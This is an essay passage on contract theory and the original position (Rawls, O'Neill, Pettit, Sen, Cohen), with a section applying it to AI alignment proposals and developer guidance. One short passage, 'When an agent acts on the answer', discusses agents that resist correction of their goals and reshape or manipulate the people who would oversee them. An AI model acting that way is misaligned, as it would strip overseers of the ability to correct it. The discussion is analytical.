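*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent might work out what self-interested, rational parties would agree to if they had perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. A real agent can't simulate this every time, so it would use shortcuts, such as following an established rule in ordinary cases and simulating a negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

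Levine and colleagues sometimes define the ideal agreement as the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Suppose two people must divide 100 units. If both get nothing without an agreement, the product is largest when each gets 50. If the first can get 40 on her own and the second nothing, the best division is 70 to 30, because each then gains 30. Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to remove this kind of advantage. Levine and colleagues exclude deception and coercion from their contracts, but a person born rich can still have a better alternative to agreement.

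Levine and colleagues tested several AI models on 240 cases, half easy and half hard. In the hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. In one type of case, an agent must decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it cannot reach the colleague. Models told to follow rules often failed the hard cases, while models told to simulate a bargain got nearly all the cases right but generated much more text. Models told to choose between the two methods had intermediate results. But the researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they derived those answers by reasoning about what the parties would agree to. The experiment shows that a model can follow this reasoning, but not that the colleague would be happy to find the file open. Nor does it show that the colleague has consented, just as Dworkin's owner did not sell her painting merely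 because she would have sold it on Monday.

Edelman and colleagues begin at an earlier stage and restrict what can count as a value. They compare their approach to a grammar, which constrains sentences without dictating what anyone says. In one method they describe, a chatbot interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how an AI should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It records what people would attend to in answering her, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

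This may well reveal agreement that slogans hide. But Edelman and colleagues list "follow Biblical teachings" among the blanket ideological statements they want to avoid collecting. For a devout participant, following those teachings may be the value itself, and kindness may matter because scripture commands it. Their grammar can also exclude goods that people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth, which Rawls counts as a primary good. The restriction makes people easier to reconcile partly because it leaves out some of what they disagree about.

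### What the developers say

*CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, invited about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for its chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic found a high degree of consensus on most statements, although the voters formed two opinion groups, and it drew up 75 principles from the results. Unlike the agreements in contract theory, this one came from actual people, but they all lived in one country, and on average each voted on only about 3 per cent of the statements. Edelman and colleagues complain that exercises of this kind produce rules that are hard to apply, such as "The AI should be fun".

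Anthropic's own guidance also appeals to an ideal. *Claude's constitution* says that people who create powerful AI can help it "embody the best in humanity". Amanda Askell is the document's primary author, and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of it, had earlier doubted that any idealising procedure could settle what a person values. Someone has to decide what counts as the best in humanity, just as someone has to decide how the people in Yudkowsky's proposal would improve.

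OpenAI has been more wary of letting its models judge what is good for everyone. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for the models to pursue on their own. The models are to follow a chain of command that includes the *Model Spec* itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

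OpenAI's goals, listed in the preamble to the 2025 document, include models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. OpenAI expects the preamble to help where it is unclear how the rest of the document applies. What people need may differ from what they ask for, so a model that relies on the preamble has to judge the difference, which reintroduces some idealisation of the user's wishes.

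### When an agent acts on the answer

Critics can dispute Rawls's description of human beings while nobody has to live under his principles, and he revised his account of primary goods after they objected. An artificial agent that acts on a mistaken description, however, may do lasting harm before anyone notices the mistake. It may also resist correction. Yudkowsky warns that an agent built to maximise a fixed goal will not let anyone change that goal.

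An artificial agent may change the people who would have corrected it. Suppose an agent dams a river and floods a valley's graveyard, and 50 years later 95 of the valley's 100 inhabitants approve. They grew up with electric light and never saw the graveyard, so their approval is poor evidence that the agent decided correctly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system which tries to satisfy people's current preferences may shift or manipulate them. Philosophers can test a starting position against considered judgments that it did not produce, but after a powerful agent has acted for a generation, there may be few judgments left that the agent did not help produce.

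The designers could inspect the predicted outcome before they start the agent, but Arbital uses the ancient Greeks again to show why this is difficult. If the Greeks looked, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and overrule a result that was better than their own ideas. If they refused on principle to look, an unforeseen fault might destroy them. Rawls does not face this choice, because he can look at the principles his description yields and adjust the description as often as he likes. Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the agent before the final decision to start it, but not adjust it to suit themselves. As he puts it, "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". Arbital considers the whole proposal too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a machine more intelligent than humans.

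Written guidance is much easier to correct, because the developer can rewrite it and train the next model on the new version. But this works only while the models still accept correction, and it leaves the decision with the developer. A user who believes the guidance misdescribes people like her can complain, but she cannot change it.

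## Proposed ways between too little and too much

Anyone who describes the parties to an imagined agreement needs a standard of relevance to decide which features of real people ought to affect the result. Such a standard looks very much like a moral principle. If it is one, the theorist must already hold the kind of principle that the agreement was supposed to supply.

### The circle

The full argument goes like this:

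1. Real people have more features than any description can include, so the theorist has to select some of them.
2. To select well, the theorist needs a standard that says which features ought to affect the choice of principles.
3. Facts about how common a feature is do not supply that standard. Nearly everyone is partial to their own case, for example, yet Rawls keeps this partiality out of the choice.
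4. So the standard is a view about what ought to count when people settle how to live together, and that is a moral principle.
5. The starting position was meant to supply the moral principles for settling how to live together.
6. So it can supply them only if the theorist brings at least one such principle to it.

The strong farmer and the weak one must choose between keeping their own crops and pooling part of them. Two theorists set up this choice differently, and each gets a result that confirms what he already thought about strength. One thinks nobody deserves credit for being born strong, so he hides the farmers' strength from them, and they agree to pool. The other thinks people are entitled to whatever their strength produces, so he lets the farmers know which of them is stronger, and the strong one refuses to pool.

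Some contract theorists would reject step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their project reductionist, because they try to derive moral reasons from non-moral ones. For Gauthier and Kavka, a feature counts if it affects what a prudent person has reason to accept, which they can decide without moral judgment. This breaks the circle, but it also means that the strong farmer's strength counts, as does the trumpeter's threat to play regardless in Braithwaite's example. A theorist who wants to exclude these advantages as unfair has to accept step 4 after all.

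Rawls came to accept that his theory needs moral premises. In a footnote to *Justice As Fairness*, he says it was an error to describe a theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice. The parties choose rationally, but only within conditions that he defends as reasonable, which is already a moral idea. Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational Choice and the Original Position*, defend the older claim. In their formulation, a principle is justified because certain choosers would rationally choose it under certain conditions. Even if this is right, the choosers and the conditions still need to be justified.

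How much this circularity matters depends on what the theorist expects the starting position to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) describes two versions of Rawls's constructivism, the view that some principles are sound because a suitable procedure would produce them. In his 1980 lectures, Rawls said that apart from the procedure "there are no reasons of justice". On that view, he could not defend the veil of ignorance by saying that it is unjust to let the rich write the rules. By 1993 he claimed only that a judgment is correct if it comes from the right procedure, and he said that the procedure rests on ideas of the person and society that nobody has constructed.

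This weaker version can survive the circularity argument, because a moral premise may be much less controversial than the conclusion it supports. Many people who agree that nobody should tailor principles to his own case have no settled opinion about economic inequality. Estlund (2016), in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, also repeats Nozick's point that anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must, to be consistent, reject at least one of its premises. An argument therefore does not beg the question merely because its opponents must reject a premise. The charge is fair when the theorist has assumed the point in dispute. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, make it against Johan Gustafsson, who had argued that the parties would not choose the difference principle. They say his models extend individual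 rationality to collective choices in a way that assumes utilitarianism.

### Leaving things out without making things up

The philosopher Onora O'Neill proposes a rule that seems to avoid having to sort essential human features from inessential ones. A theorist may leave features out of a description, which she calls abstraction, but may not add false or flattering ones, which she calls idealisation. A map that omits hills can still be accurate in everything it shows, but one that marks a marsh as firm ground could drown a traveller who relies on it. By this test, Rawls may leave out citizens' religion, but he may not describe them as cooperating fully over a complete life, since nobody can do so as an infant.

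The rule is attractive because reasoning that assumes nothing false about anyone should hold for everyone. Theorists do not have to know which features are essential, because they can leave out all the doubtful ones.

But the parties may then be unable to choose. When the strong farmer and the weak one both know who they are, the strong one agrees to pool only if he cares enough about the other's well-being. Rawls makes the parties mutually disinterested, so they have no such concern. Most people do, so O'Neill's rule forbids describing them this way. If the theorist instead leaves out how much the farmers care about each other, he cannot work out what the strong one will choose. He can still say that the weak farmer prefers pooling, because this is true whether the weak farmer cares about his neighbour not at all or as much as about himself. The theorist can therefore work out a choice without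 specifying a feature only if that feature would not have changed the choice.

The veil of ignorance has a similar limit. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the veil requires the primary goods to be neutral between ways of life but cannot make them neutral. Behind the veil, the parties don't know their own aims, so the theorist has to specify something for them to want.

In *Constructivism in Rawls and Kant*, O'Neill (2015) contrasts Rawls's constructivism with another Kantian form of the view. Following Kant, she tests principles by whether everyone could adopt them together, not by what imagined parties want. A principle of injuring others fails because those who are injured badly enough can no longer act on it. A principle of deceiving others whenever it is advantageous also fails, because it would destroy the trust that deceivers depend on.

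O'Neill's approach derives some real prohibitions from very few assumptions. It rules out a farmer taking his neighbour's harvest by force, but it does not decide between pooling harvests and keeping them, because both farmers could live by either rule. O'Neill also has to say who belongs to "everyone". She answers that people's own actions show whom they take to be capable of acting and suffering. A man who bothers to deceive his servant, for example, cannot consistently deny that the servant has a mind. That is a good argument against the master, but it still needs a moral principle to show that the servant's mind gives him a claim to be considered.

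### The grammar of one language

Pettit thought Rawls had in effect written the grammar of one language, and he was willing to give up universality. Rawls took the comparison with grammar from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, which has two kinds of theory. A particular grammar gives the rules of one language, while universal grammar sets the limits within which every language must work. Pettit thought the best candidate for a universal grammar of justice was the philosophical study of what can count as a moral view at all.

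If two grammars generate exactly the same English sentences, Chomsky would prefer the one that fits universal grammar better. Pettit finds no comparable basis for choosing between theories of justice that match our judgments equally well. He imagines a theory built around a divine lawgiver whose judgments always agree with ours, which would also be in reflective equilibrium. Rawls and most of his readers would still prefer the theory built on rational parties, but the only reason Pettit can find is that the contract is a "native flower" of Western democracy. He sees nothing scandalous in this, since a theory can help people examine their sense of justice without showing that it is independent of their history.

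Rawls later moved in the same direction. In 1971 he ended *A Theory of Justice* by saying that the original position lets us see the human situation from all social and temporal points of view. By 1985, in *Justice As Fairness*, he wanted to avoid claims to universal truth. He now started from ideas he took to be latent in the public culture of a democracy, above all the idea of society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. He said that this idea of the citizen is a moral conception, not a scientific account of human nature. He left open whether the theory could be extended to other kinds of society.

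Macpherson's charge against Hobbes therefore does not apply to Rawls, who no longer presents anyone as natural man. But some of the ideas in a democratic culture conflict. Rawls describes a long disagreement between a tradition from Locke, which stresses personal rights and the rule of law, and one from Rousseau, which stresses equal political liberty and public life. American public culture has also contained a good deal of racial hierarchy. Cureton, in *Justice and the crooked wood of human nature*, says that Rawls takes his starting points from what rational and reasonable people have tended to endorse over time, not from a sociological survey. That would exclude racial hierarchy, but it uses a standard of reasonableness to select among a culture's ideas, so the circularity has only moved from human nature to culture.

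Historical study of Rawls makes it even harder to say whose sense of justice he was describing. *Historicizing Rawls* collects readings from the decade after his book appeared. The sociologist Daniel Bell thought Rawls's book was the most comprehensive modern attempt to justify a socialist ethic. Friedrich Hayek, a defender of free markets, thought his own differences with Rawls were "more verbal than substantial". Others read the book as a justification of American social programmes of the 1960s, or as the philosophy of the British Labour Party. In 1978 the philosopher Brian Barry suggested that someone write about the book as a Rorschach test.

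Pettit could reply that these readers were arguing about policy. He had already noted that people in Western democracies disagree about particular questions of justice, but he thought they agreed on more general ones when they set politics aside. Mari Matsuda, in 1986, doubted even the general agreement. According to *Historicizing Rawls*, she thought legal and political theorists had used abstraction to hide that they were describing elite white men, and she asked what a theory of justice would look like if it started from a feminist tradition that included the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the poet Audre Lorde. A speaker of a minority dialect may object in the same way to a grammar of "English".

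The comparison with grammar is weakest when a theorist judges outsiders. English speakers don't think the French are making a mistake by putting most adjectives after the noun, but people who condemn slavery think slaveholders were wrong, even those whose whole community approved of it.

Rawls gave outsiders a partial answer in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reused the original position with representatives of whole societies, who do not know their society's population, wealth or resources. Liberal societies agree on eight principles, including non-intervention, human rights and a duty to help societies too burdened to support decent institutions. He argued that some undemocratic societies, which he called decent peoples, would accept the same principles. A decent people may have a hierarchy, but it must protect everyone's life, subsistence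 and personal property, forbid forced labour and allow some freedom of conscience.

On Rawls's account, a liberal society can tell a decent one that it must not enslave anyone, but it has no right to intervene just because women there cannot vote. This policy is cautious and perhaps wise, but it offers little to a woman there who wants the vote. Critics object that Rawls should have asked what all the individuals in the world would agree to, instead of letting societies agree on their members' behalf. He also permits intervention against regimes that violate human rights, although their rulers are not parties to the agreement and may share none of the ideas behind it. In their case, at least, he still treats some principles as if they apply whether or not a culture accepts them.

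### Keeping what survives

If every description of the parties is open to objection, a theorist might try many descriptions and keep the principles that most of them support. Rawls alone proposed several. Gaus and Thrasher trace his models from early strategic ones, through the use of maximin behind the veil, to a late version that serves as a guide to what is reasonable, and compare them with Harsanyi's model of equal chances. Scientists use a similar method, robustness analysis, when they vary the doubtful assumptions in a model to see which results remain.

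Of the three societies from the discussion of risk, A had the highest average, B was best for its worst-off group, and C was in between on both measures. As a test, the parties compared them under nine rules: the highest average, maximin, three different floors, and four degrees of caution in Buchak's formula. They chose each society under three of the rules.

Counting would not help much even if one society had won. A theorist who adds floors of 3, 4, 6 and 7 gets four more results in favour of C without learning anything new about justice. To prevent this, the theorist must decide which descriptions are different enough to count separately and which are too unreasonable to count at all. These decisions can be contentious, as Weithman's 2025 objection to Buchak shows. He points out that her defence against the famous criticism that utilitarianism blurs the distinction between persons depends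 on a version of the equal-chance assumption. If he is right to reject that assumption, perhaps none of the results that rely on it should count.

Still, the method can exclude some options. Suppose a fourth society has worst-off, middle and best-off groups at levels 1, 18 and 40. Some people would have a reason to want it, because its best-off group does better than anyone in A, B or C, but all nine rules reject it. A supporter of maximin and a supporter of the highest average can therefore both oppose it, even if they disagree about which of the other societies is best.

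Such agreement may not be evidence of anything. *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) argues that an influential account of why robust results deserve trust does not apply when the models make incompatible assumptions about the system they represent. Rawls's and Harsanyi's models are incompatible in this way, since Rawls denies the parties any probabilities and Harsanyi gives them equal chances of occupying any position. Robust results can also be hard to find. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg found that weakening the idealisations in models of how scientists divide up research sometimes reversed the result. The result for the two farmers was not robust either, since a change in the value of rest removed their reason to prefer private property.

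In contract theory, it can be useful to show that a principle follows from several different descriptions of what is essential to human beings, even if this is not evidence of a hidden moral truth. Anyone who accepts one of those descriptions then has a reason to accept the principle. Rawls hoped for something like this in his idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people of different faiths and philosophies support the same political principles, each from their own point of view.

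Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014), in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance*, argue that people would still disagree behind the veil, though their disagreements would have a different structure, and suggest using consensus models to resolve these disagreements. In one common type of model, each person repeatedly averages their opinion with other people's, giving more weight to those they respect more.

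Suppose one party wants a floor of 6 and another wants 8. The first gives her own view a weight of three-quarters and the other's a quarter, while the second weights both equally. They end up at about 6.7 and choose C, whose worst-off group has 7. If the second party is the more stubborn one, they end up at about 7.3, which rules out C, so they choose B. This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement if the weights reflect good judgment, but if they reflect stubbornness or social rank, the result depends on the kind of advantage that the veil was supposed to remove.

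### Real discussions and modest comparisons

Rawls makes the parties reason alike, so one of them can choose for all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a growing body of work that questions this, including Muldoon's and Gaus's. A single standpoint may not contain all the relevant information, and people with different perspectives may find better arrangements together than any of them would alone. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas went further and wanted the people affected to hold the discussion themselves. On his view, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion that excludes nobody and in which only the better argument carries weight.

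An advantage of real discussion is that socialists and nuns can tell the others what they want from society, whereas Rawls had to guess. If the theorist has mistaken a local habit for human nature, someone who lacks the habit may point this out.

But threats can distort a discussion. Suppose a landlord and twenty tenants discuss the rents, and all the tenants say the rents are fair. If the landlord can evict anyone who disagrees, their agreement is worthless. To discount it, the theorist has to judge what the tenants would have said without the threat, which makes them imagined parties again. Habermas does not deny that his conditions are ideal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among the theorists who idealise to correct for bias and false belief. His idealisation is milder than Rawls's because it concerns how people talk more than what they are like. Someone still has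 to decide that fear of eviction spoils an agreement while fear of losing an argument does not. Sesha, who cannot speak, would also still need someone to speak for her.

Amartya Sen thinks the search for a perfectly just society is unnecessary. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he says that comparing the heights of two mountains doesn't require knowing that Everest is the highest. Similarly, people can agree that ending a famine would make the world more just even if they disagree about what perfect justice would be.

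Comparisons of justice still need a standard. In Sen's best-known example, three children claim a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one is so poor that he has no other toys, and one made it. A sensible person could accept the reason behind each claim, and Sen doubts that any impartial method will always select one of them. A critic can ask why he leaves out a child who claims the flute because he is the eldest son, a reason that some families would treat as decisive. Sen would ask whether that reason survives open and impartial scrutiny, including by people from elsewhere, but he must then defend that standard too.

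The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that critics like Sen must rely on universal principles if they want to measure injustice fully. This objection to Sen is too strong because he does not need a full measure. A famine that a government could easily have prevented is unjust under nearly every serious theory of justice, so he can condemn it without choosing between the theories. His approach works for the same reason that the fourth society could be rejected under all nine rules. It also has the same limit, since people who have ended the famine cannot use it to choose between A, B and C.

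### A display of what people already accept

The remaining response is to concede that the theorist puts moral commitments into the device and gets their consequences out. Hume made an early version of this complaint about Locke. He thought the social contract was unnecessary, because usefulness explains both why we should obey government and why we should keep promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Rawls's behalf by comparing the agreement to a rule of inference. A proof's axioms supply the reasons for its theorem, but the proof still needs rules of inference. In the same way, the agreement connects the reasons built into the original position with the principles that follow from them.

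In *Original position arguments*, De Coninck and Van De Putte report an emerging view that such arguments help people sort out their intuitions about fair procedures, even if they cannot single out one principle of justice.

On this response, the original position has a modest use, which is to show people what follows from commitments they already hold. The results can still surprise them. A man may sincerely accept that nobody should design rules to suit their own sex, yet never have applied this to the division of housework. Okin drew out a consequence of the device that Rawls had largely ignored when she asked what the parties would say about the family. Someone who rejects the commitment learns less, though he can at least see exactly where he disagrees. The response therefore accepts the circularity argument and gives up the hope of persuading people who share none of the premises.

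G. A. Cohen thought that even this gives facts about people too large a role. Estlund illustrates Cohen's argument with a rule against hitting people. The rule depends on the fact that blows hurt. But that fact matters only because it is wrong to hurt people, and this deeper principle would still be true if blows did not hurt. Cohen says that one can ask of any principle that rests on a fact why that fact matters, and that the answers soon lead to a principle that rests on no facts.

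If Cohen is right, showing that a trait is essential to human beings would not be enough to give it a place in the foundations of justice, because even a trait that everyone has matters only if some principle makes it matter. Cohen thinks Rawls is wrong to call his principles fundamental, since the parties choose them partly in the light of psychology and economics.

Estlund accepts most of Cohen's argument but doubts that it harms Rawls. A Rawlsian can say that the deeper principle is that institutions ought to follow the principles the parties would choose in the original position, given whatever the facts are. This principle does not depend on facts about human beings, and Cohen himself acknowledges that it leaves the content of Rawls's two principles unchanged. Estlund compares this to a problem in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Someone who says that murder is wrong because God forbids it must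 also think that we ought to obey God, and God's commands cannot be what makes that true. Similarly, the original position cannot give itself the authority to settle questions of justice.

Cureton defends Rawls differently. On his reading, Rawls stipulates what a citizen and a society are and then works out which principles suit them, without relying on any facts. Facts matter later, when we ask whether actual people fit the model and could live by its principles. This answers Cohen, but it does not resolve the case of the woman who has vowed never to revise her faith, because she can accept the derivation and still deny that she is the kind of citizen Rawls stipulates.

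Cohen's other objection is that the parties are choosing rules of regulation, which people adopt for many reasons besides justice. His example, which Estlund simplifies, is public compensation for storm damage. Full compensation is unfair to careful owners, because they pay for their own precautions while careless neighbours do not. Making each owner bear the first $200 of repairs reduces the unfairness without ending it. An owner who faces a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 in damage expects to lose only $20 by doing nothing, so he won't buy shutters for $50. The government could inspect every house and pay according to the care each owner took, but that might be very expensive. Cohen says the parties would reject inspection to save money even though it would be the most just scheme, so what they choose is not justice.

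Cohen argues that justice is at least partly about how people fare compared with one another, so any attention to total cost departs from it. Estlund replies that this does not show that cost lies outside justice. He compares the argument to saying that a pumpkin pie is less of a pie because pumpkin contains no crust. Estlund's reply seems right. Money spent on inspectors cannot be spent on Sesha's care, and it would be strange if that were irrelevant to justice. But Cohen's example still has some force, since the careful owner may reasonably feel that the cheaper scheme treats her unfairly even if it is the best one available.

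Estlund thinks Cohen never quite made a further objection, about morally bad facts. Suppose a school for a minority costs 10 units to build but another 30 to guard, because bigoted neighbours would attack it. If the parties decide that 40 is too much, the neighbours' bigotry has changed what counts as just. Rawls can answer this case, because he tells the parties to assume that everyone will comply with the principles they choose. Nobody in a fully just society would attack the school, so it would not need guards.

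Assuming full compliance is less helpful with the skilled weaver, who works harder only if she earns more than the labourer. Rawls's principles apply to institutions and leave her free to bargain over her pay, so she complies with them. Cohen thinks those principles should also govern her choice of work, and would compare her demand to a ransom. If he is right, the assumption of full compliance rules out her demand as well as the bigots' attacks. The theorist therefore cannot tell the parties whether to expect her demand without first knowing what justice requires of her, which is one of the things the parties were supposed to decide.
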